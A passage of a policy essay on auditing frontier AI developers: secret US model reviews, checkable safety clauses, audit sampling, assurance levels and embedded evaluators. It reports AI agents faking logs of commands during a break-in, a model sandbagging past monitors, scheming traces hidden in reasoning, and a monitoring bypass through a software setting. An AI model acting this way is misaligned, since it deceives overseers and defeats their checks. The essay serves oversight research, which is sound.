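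Adam Thierer of R Street, who worries about regulation as well as secrecy, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's newsletter. He predicts that it will be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants federal oversight, but in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Even OpenAI, which attended the meeting, had hoped for "defined criteria, timelines", its global affairs chief Chris Lehane said just beforehand.

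Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. The White House official said that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but those three had already commented on a draft. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the talks. Semafor pointed out on the day of the meeting that such companies could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in, since they would be agreeing to rules they hadn't read.

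Being exempt from the review may help open-weight developers catch up with the leading labs, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan reports this fear but gives no example of a lost customer. Publishing the rules would help even if the exemption stayed, because developers could show customers exactly what the government had and hadn't checked. The exemption also appears to leave out the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Nolan says concern Washington most.

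The administration could reply that outsiders don't need to know the terms because participation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that participation is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The think tank, a regular critic of the president, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that a company that has seen this happen to a competitor will find it hard to decline an invitation to take part.

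Both episodes happened before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of pressure on developers rather than of how the framework operates, but they still weaken the claim that the rules are optional. When the EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem with harmonised standards, it gave more weight to whether companies had a realistic alternative than to the word "voluntary". American courts have made no equivalent ruling on this framework, but the same reasoning applies.

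### What someone outside the room could verify

An outside auditor would have only the order, the leaks and whatever the participants chose to announce. The auditor could use these to establish that a framework exists and roughly when officials finished it, but not to check how they applied it to any particular model.

OpenAI released Astra a month after the White House meeting. To find out whether the government should have reviewed it under the framework, an auditor would need the threshold and Astra's result on the classified benchmark. To check the review itself, they would also need the dates on which officials and trusted partners received the model. OpenAI could announce those dates, but the auditor still couldn't tell whether the review had met the framework's terms.

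An auditor working inside OpenAI would do better, because they might be able to see the access logs, but they would still need the exact wording of the rule. If it limits employees' access, the auditor can't tell whether a log entry is a violation without knowing which employees and which uses the rule covers. A participating company may have the text, but the confidentiality terms are also unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether the company may show the text to an auditor or whether the auditor may report its contents.

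The order lets a developer that missed the meeting ask the government whether its model is covered, but the developer would have little means of checking the answer. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. That last provision is standard in executive orders, but it matters more when the criteria are secret.

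Favouritism would also be hard to detect, because anyone who could see neither the criteria nor the list would struggle to tell a fair selection from a biased one. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

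### Public syllabus, secret questions

Professional examinations can keep their questions secret without hiding the rules. The organisations behind the US medical licensing exam publish an outline of its content, sample questions and the minimum passing score. They keep the live questions secret and forbid candidates to share them. Candidates still know what to study, and a doctor who thinks the exam neglects an important subject can point to the gap in the outline. Similarly, restaurants can read the hygiene code but aren't told when inspectors will come.

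A government could run a cyber test in the same way. It could publish the abilities it tests, the general level that triggers a review, how long the review lasts and how to challenge a result. It could keep the target systems, the flaws and the solutions secret. If the exact threshold would reveal intelligence, officials could describe the level in words instead of giving a figure, much as OpenAI does.

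The comparison fails in some important ways. Medical students who study the outline become better doctors, which is what the examiners want. A developer facing a test of dangerous abilities may prefer a low score, and could use a detailed outline to train its model to hide an ability instead of removing it. Secret questions help against this only if they differ enough from the published samples. Surprise inspections are also hard to copy, because the developer starts the US review by volunteering a model and so knows when it will happen.

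Thousands of people sit a medical exam, so the examiners can analyse the results statistically and drop questions that good candidates keep getting wrong. Only a handful of frontier models exist at any time, which makes it much harder to tell whether a poor result reflects the model or a flawed test. Someone independent would have to examine the hidden test items directly, and would need a security clearance if the benchmark were classified. The government also has more at stake than an exam board because it wants to use these models for its own cyber defence. Publishing the rules would not remove that conflict of interest, but outsiders could then compare the government's decisions with the rules.

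## What makes a safety requirement checkable

Outsiders can check whether a company follows a published rule only if some conduct would clearly break it. In the third version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use) "may be updated if deemed necessary". Nobody could catch the company breaking this rule, because it complies whether or not it updates a safety case. Stelling and colleagues compared this version with the previous one and found that the earlier wording was "will be updated".

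The people who write European standards deal with this problem partly through grammar. Bisconti and Galisai explain that in these texts "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An auditor can find a breach only where there is a requirement, but the right verb isn't enough. A fully checkable requirement has seven parts:

- Subject: the models or activities that the rule covers.
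- Trigger: the event that brings the duty into force.
- Action: what the company must then do.
- Threshold: the result that obliges the company to do something more, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release.
- Deadline: the latest time for the action, counted from an event that someone can date.
- Record: the document or log that the company must create and keep.
- Person responsible: the holder of a named post, who must make sure the action happens.

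Some rules don't need all of these parts. For example, a duty to publish a report twice a year needs no threshold. But when a rule lacks a part it needs, the auditor has to guess.

### One vague clause, two honest auditors

Suppose a company promises to "test for dangerous capabilities before major releases." In January it tests a model's hacking skills. It then trains the model for another month, gives it a web browser, and in March sells access to business customers as version 4.1. It never tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

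Two careful auditors agree on every fact but disagree about whether the company kept its promise, because the company left them to decide what the promise meant. One finds that the company kept it, since it tested for a dangerous capability before the release, and going from 4.0 to 4.1 may not even count as major. The other finds a breach. The browser lets the model do things it couldn't do before, so this auditor considers the release major. The company also tested an earlier version than the one it sold and ignored biology, which most developers treat as a leading danger.

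Auditors could also disagree about what counts as a test. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests omitted basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much of the models' ability, but some auditors might still reject such tests.

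The promise also sets no threshold for withholding a model. The company could discover that its model can design weapons at an expert level, release it the next day, and still have kept its promise to test before release.

Here is a version with all seven parts, using invented numbers:

> Within the 30 days before anyone outside the company first gets access to a new or further-trained model, the testing team will run every test in Annex A on the exact version that outsiders will use. If the model completes 20% or more of the tasks on any test, the company will withhold it until the safeguards in Annex B are working. The head of safety will sign a report of the results at least five working days before release. The company will keep the report and the test logs for five years.

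| Part | In the new clause | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | New or further-trained models | A complete list of training runs, to find any model the company left out |
| Trigger | First access by an outsider | Access logs and customer contracts |
| Action | Every Annex A test, on the version outsiders will use | Test logs, and digital fingerprints showing that the tested and released files match |
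| Threshold | 20% of the tasks on any test | Raw results and scoring rules, plus proof that any required safeguards worked before release |
| Deadline | Tests within 30 days before release, report five working days before | Timestamps that staff can't change afterwards |
| Record | Signed report and logs, kept for five years | The report and logs themselves |
| Person responsible | Head of safety | The signature, and proof of who held the post |

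The auditors would now agree that the company broke the rule in March, since it tested the wrong version and presumably skipped some of Annex A. But the new clause would not cover a company that gave an old model a browser without retraining it, or one that used a dangerous model only internally.

The threshold also needs more work because a model's score can vary between runs. If a test has 100 tasks and the model has a one-in-five chance of passing each, its score will typically vary by about four percentage points. It might score 17% on one run and 22% on the next, and a company in a hurry could stop testing after the first. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to define acceptable variation and require confidence intervals. In this clause, the company should at least fix the number of runs and specify whether the average or the best result counts.

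### A real clause against the same list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk analysis of certain models it uses internally. Anthropic will publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has publicly analysed. The commitment covers risks from automated AI research, or from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings.

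The action and the record are clear, since anyone can see whether Anthropic has published an analysis. The deadline is harder to check because the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, and the clause sets no date by which Anthropic must make one. It also provides no measure of "significantly exceed". If Anthropic used a powerful new model internally for four months and then published its analysis, an outsider couldn't tell whether the analysis was on time or three months late. An auditor might learn from internal messages when staff reached their conclusion, but the clause doesn't require anyone to record that date, or a decision that a model fell short of the threshold.

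Elsewhere, the policy makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing its implementation and for making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the person who answers for compliance can also decide what the policy's words mean.

Other commitments in the policy are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Any reader can check the timing. The reports must also cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". People may disagree about what counts as "large-scale", but an auditor could at least look at what the model was doing, without having to work out what the company thought of it.

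Publishing its policy helped Anthropic fix a threshold that was too unclear to check. In February 2026, the threshold was a level of AI progress that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The current policy explains that if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve that, so a model could cross the threshold on one reading but not on the other.

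### Procedure and substance

An auditor could confirm that a company followed the rewritten clause perfectly without learning whether the Annex A tests are any good or whether 20% is a sensible limit. The clause is mainly about procedure (whether the company ran the tests, met the deadlines and signed the report) rather than substance (whether the model is safe enough). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between compliance reviews, which verify whether a company follows its framework, and adequacy reviews, which evaluate whether the framework is good enough.

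A rule can also directly require a substantive result. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show how hard this is to check, using an app claimed to detect the skin cancer melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, a program that labels everyone healthy misses every case but is still right 9,980 times, which is 99.8% accuracy.

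Whether a system counts as accurate enough depends on four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them (catching more cancers usually means alarming more healthy people), which data to test on, and what minimum score to set. Each choice depends partly on which mistakes matter most, so two competent auditors could choose differently. The Act requires companies to list and justify their measures. An auditor can easily confirm that a justification exists, but judging whether it is right is much harder. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to help mainly with procedure and to leave the difficult choices to companies and, ultimately, the authorities that enforce the law.

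Frontier developers have the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A procedural review could confirm that Anthropic made the assessment, but not that its conclusion was correct. Such a review would still be useful because it could reveal that a company had skipped the assessment.

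### Box-ticking and ageing

Precise rules can encourage people to satisfy the checklist instead of improving safety. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which a company must keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. One of the yes/no checks is whether the company has designated two team members to monitor the safety case. The company would pass this check even if neither of them ever read it. Staff may also change their habits around a scheduled review and then change them back.

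Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become box-ticking when commitments are so vague that a wide range of behaviour satisfies them. Even a shallow checklist, if it is precise, lets an auditor report what the company did.

A more serious objection is that requirements can become outdated. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a safety buffer to allow for a sixfold scale-up of its models. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It concluded from this and other lapses, including the missed three-month testing deadline, that it needed to make its policy more flexible. That conclusion was convenient for Anthropic, but a rule that nobody knows how to follow doesn't help auditors either.

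Defenders of precise rules can reply that a rule may specify the outcome and leave the method open, as EU product laws do when they leave the technical details to standards. A safety framework could require that outside experts, given 200 hours, fail to get weapons instructions from a model in at least 99% of their attempts. The company could meet this with filters, different training or a technique that nobody has invented yet. Bisconti and Galisai propose a related split, where general standards define families of tests and sector-specific documents set the pass marks. A robustness test could then have different pass marks for medical systems and railways.

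This reply is convincing where people can measure the outcome, but much less so elsewhere. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Developers can choose their methods, but there is no agreed way to measure the result. Anthropic concedes that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

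In such cases a company can still specify in advance how it will update its methods. For example, Google DeepMind expects its security measures "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company name the sources it will rely on for new ideas, explain how it will choose among them, and make someone responsible for putting them into practice. An auditor could then check whether the company had updated its methods as promised. Similarly, a company that says it "may" consult outside experts could specify when it must.

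### How real frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, giving equal weight to each of the four parts they expect in a complete framework. Each framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute them.

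Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the totals matter less than where the companies lost marks.

The companies scored especially low on setting thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk, and none scored above 10% on those for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they would test, though Anthropic scored 100% for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Nine scored 25% or less on naming someone responsible for each risk. The companies did much better on how they decide whether to proceed with a model, where ten scored at least 50%. Most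 of them describe how they will make that decision in more detail than the results that would force it.

Scores for external audit varied widely:

- G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance with the framework.
- Anthropic scored 75% for its roughly annual review, which covers procedure only.
- OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security and safeguards, without an audit of whether it follows the framework. Amazon also scored 50%.
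- Cohere scored 25%.
- Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI scored 10%, and NVIDIA scored zero.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so G42's 90% does not show that an audit has taken place or that the auditor was competent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and the researchers rescored them. Both frameworks became less precise in places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially speeding up AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", without the figure or the dates. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments.

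Anthropic's scores are for its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similarly capable model. The new commitment is weaker, and it is also harder to check, since Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether such conditions apply.

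Anthropic's rewritten framework keeps the annual procedural review, so its 75% score for external audit probably still holds. Anthropic might now score higher on another criterion, which is whether a company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None of the twelve companies had made that promise, but Anthropic now lets external reviewers of its Risk Reports publish anything except confidential information.

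### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a compliance review into six questions and offer three possible answers to each. A company can combine these answers in different ways, within limits.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with a firm that tests AI models | The same, with several kinds of specialist |
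| What evidence? | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and the models |
| How to assess? | Grade the framework as written | Turn key commitments into a short list of checks | Turn commitments into a detailed list of checks |
| What to publish? | That a review happened | The overall result, with a private summary for selected parties | A summary, with private details for selected parties |
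| What if the company fails? | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The third question bears most directly on checkability. Reviewers who grade a framework as written have the same trouble as the two auditors in March. The alternative is to turn each commitment into an objective, and each objective into "controls", which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as a quarterly review of threats. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each objective. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-level maturity scale, but think this goes beyond a compliance review because the company has to define several levels of performance instead of one.

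Under this proposal, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review. A company that made a vague promise in public could then decide in private what the promise meant. It could reduce this problem by publishing the controls, except any that would help an attacker.

The minimalist review would reveal very little about whether a company had complied with a clause like the rewritten one. An organisation chart could confirm that the company has a head of safety, but nothing in the reviewer's file would show which version of the model the team had tested. Homewood and colleagues accept that such evidence gives limited assurance, but they still recommend the minimalist or the more ambitious version for a company's first review because both are achievable. Even a company that promises delays would keep a good deal of control, since it could choose to act only on the findings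 it agreed with.

One suggestion that is easier to carry out than others, and could be especially useful, is for reviewers to list every commitment that needs a more exact definition. If companies published these lists, outsiders would know which commitments the reviewers had trouble checking. Companies may have legal reasons to keep their wording vague, but they would have to defend it publicly.

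### Changing the rule before a release

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a policy footnote about its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft required for models above certain capability thresholds. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

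Suppose an auditor had asked on 13 May whether Anthropic's defences could stop a highly skilled employee, acting alone, from stealing the model. The answer would have mattered for compliance, because the policy didn't exclude that employee. By the release on 22 May, the policy had changed to exclude them. An auditor applying the new version could correctly report that Anthropic complied, even if its defences would not have met the earlier version.

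Nobody has shown that Anthropic's defences would have failed the old standard. Anthropic calls the revision minor, and it may have corrected a standard that was unrealistic. But outsiders can't distinguish that from a company weakening a standard it was about to fail, unless they can see how its defences measured up to the old text. Anthropic did publish a marked-up comparison, so readers could at least see the change. Stelling and colleagues want all companies to publish logs explaining their revisions, for the same reason.

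Outsiders can't tell from a log of policy changes alone which version applies to a release. A company could make this clear in advance by promising to judge each model under the rules in force when testing began, or by giving, say, 60 days' notice before it loosens a rule. Anthropic's current policy requires neither. Anthropic must publish a new version by the date it takes effect, so it could loosen a requirement and release a model under the looser version on the same day.

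xAI changed its rules after a release. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. It released its Grok 4 model in July, and Stelling and colleagues report that the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI had never formally adopted them, so this wasn't a breach, but anyone who checked Grok 4 against the final framework would have found no such threshold to compare it with.

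## What auditors need to see, and how sure they can be

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubled rate of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite answer in the private version. Anthropic's best estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

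METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

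Anyone could read the threshold, but only people with the private figures could tell how close Anthropic was to it. Any precise rule can likewise leave outsiders knowing what evidence they need but unable to get it. For example, a company could publish the exact tests it will run, the score that triggers safeguards and the deadline for its report, while keeping the test logs, the results and the list of training runs private.

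### What each kind of access can settle

Auditors can ask a developer for several kinds of access, and each suits some requirements better than others.

| Access | Requirements it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published a policy or report on time, with the promised contents | Whether the contents are true |
| Queries to the model | Whether a given version refuses certain requests or reaches a certain score | Whether the company ran its own tests, and how other versions behave |
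| Model internals | Whether the tested and released files match, and whether further training brings out a hidden ability | How staff use the model |
| Training records | Which models exist, when tests ran, and what behaviour the training rewarded | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff interviews | Who made a decision, and whether people follow the written procedure | Whether people remember correctly and speak freely |
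| Internal deployments | Whether monitoring covers the work that AI does inside the company | Whether it still will next month |
| Security controls | Who can reach the model, and whether known attacks succeed | Attacks that nobody tried |

Published figures can be accurate but misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who read only the published figure would have had little reason to ask about those tests.

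Until recently, outside testers mostly worked by querying models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 for deception, cyberattack and help with laboratory work. Queries can show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one convincing demonstration is enough. They are much less reliable for showing that it lacks one, because the tester may not have found the right prompt or the model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted, could underperform in ways that even monitors designed to catch it missed.

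It helps testers to read the model's raw reasoning, the working it writes before it answers. Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which automated monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, compared with 52% when they couldn't. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

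A finished model may show no trace of a problem that was visible earlier in its training. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), warns that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model learns to leave them out of its reasoning or phrase them innocently. To notice this, auditors need versions of the model saved during training. They also need training records to check promises about how a company trains its models. For example, a developer might promise never to reward a model for what it writes in its reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide its intentions. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had caused such rewards in 8% of training episodes, which an auditor would be unlikely to discover by chatting with the finished model.

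Interviews can reveal practices that nobody wrote down, and auditors can compare what staff tell them with the official account. METR also sent the four companies a detailed questionnaire about their internal AI use and monitoring, and got information that wasn't in the companies' public documents. But employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels auditors can't see.

Auditors can answer some questions about internal use only by trying to break the company's safeguards. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one software setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from something other than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the monitors skipped it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.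 A bug also left "subagents", which an agent starts to do part of its work, entirely unmonitored. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

Security controls are among the hardest things to show an auditor, because a description of the defences would also help an attacker. Anthropic reports running only some of its internal agents in sandboxes (sealed-off environments). An auditor could ask how the company decides which agents need one, then instruct a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has examined these controls.

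Auditors need to check even detailed logs against other evidence. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, they found that OpenAI's agents had learned to fake records of their actions, including commands they never ran. About 7% of the transcripts they reviewed showed signs of these techniques.

### How many records to read

Auditors rarely have time to read everything. Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 release decisions, counting every occasion on which it gave staff or customers access to a new version of a model, and 2% of the decisions broke a rule. An auditor picks 30 records at random. Each has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 30 are clean is:

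$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.545$$

The auditor therefore has about a 45% chance of finding at least one breach, slightly worse than a coin toss. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs a sample of $n$ records such that $0.98^n$ is no more than 0.05:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

That means reading 149 records. This number depends heavily on the breach rate but very little on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. If only 0.2% of decisions broke the rule, the auditor would need about 1,500 records. At the original 2% rate, an auditor who misses half of the breaches they read would need 299 records.

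A clean result from a small sample is weak evidence. If an auditor checks 30 randomly chosen records and finds no breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at a 95% confidence level. Sampling works best for routine duties that a company performs thousands of times. Decisions about whether to release a new flagship model are much rarer, and a single bad one could be catastrophic, so an auditor should read the records of all of them.

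The calculation also assumes that every record has an equal chance of selection. If the developer picks the records, it can choose only from the 9,800 clean ones, and the auditor would then have no chance of finding a breach, whether it received 149 records or 1,000. Even an honest developer could bias the sample by offering its best-documented decisions as a convenience, because the teams that document carefully are probably also the teams that follow the rules.

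Developers can also bias the sample through timing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may be more willing to invite assessors when it expects a good result, and that a predictable schedule gives it time to tidy its documents. Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Such visits are awkward at an AI company, which must first vet the visitors and arrange secure equipment, but assessors who already work in the building could draw a sample on any day.

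A random sample from a log can't reveal breaches that are missing from the log. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the Hugging Face transcripts, because some of the agents' computing environments had reset or shut down early. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records kept for other purposes, such as bills for computing time.

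### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. A level describes confidence in the findings, so a company could receive a damning report at AAL-2 or a favourable one at AAL-1.

- **AAL-1:** Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
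- **AAL-2:** Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
- **AAL-3:** Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted, and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. This is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
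- **AAL-4:** Auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything significant. This isn't feasible yet either.

In practice, the levels might differ roughly in how an auditor checks the release log. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept records that the company had selected. At AAL-2, they might draw their own sample from the log, and at AAL-3 they might compare the log with independent records to see whether anything was missing. At AAL-4, they would have to be able to catch a company that had forged those records as well, or had trained a model on computers it never declared.

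METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, probably belongs near the bottom of the scale. It drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR learned much more than the public could, but all of that material came from Anthropic.

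An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. A three-week visit in March could support a confident finding about a company's monitoring at that time, but not about its monitoring in June. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. They would also vary the length and frequency of the work by subject. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated checks for things that change constantly, such as how a model responds to queries.

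### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors are supposed to see more of what the company itself knows. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that security and trade secrets prevent the company from publishing all of its safety evidence, so it wants METR to examine the evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions" instead.

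Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require them to redact some sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

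OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with four organisations and a separate scope for each. The table compares the terms that the companies and assessors have described.

| Assessor | Scope | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Ongoing; six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
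| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; six staff with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring, agreed provisionally | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
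| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | A public report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own analysis platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

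(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for doing well.)

Apollo Research's part of the programme has the most clearly checkable design. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessors could refute the third claim with one clear counterexample, but they could not completely confirm it however much they searched.

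OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he used the phrase "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have comparable access. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo has said the terms don't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Other safety researchers made similar criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

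In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, although the two organisations haven't settled the details.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give assessors any information they request, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them. They also recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR's ongoing presence at Anthropic comes closest to this. A six-week pilot can't show whether a company fixed a problem and kept it fixed.

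Publication rules matter as much as access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased at the time. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's full findings. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, but the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report.

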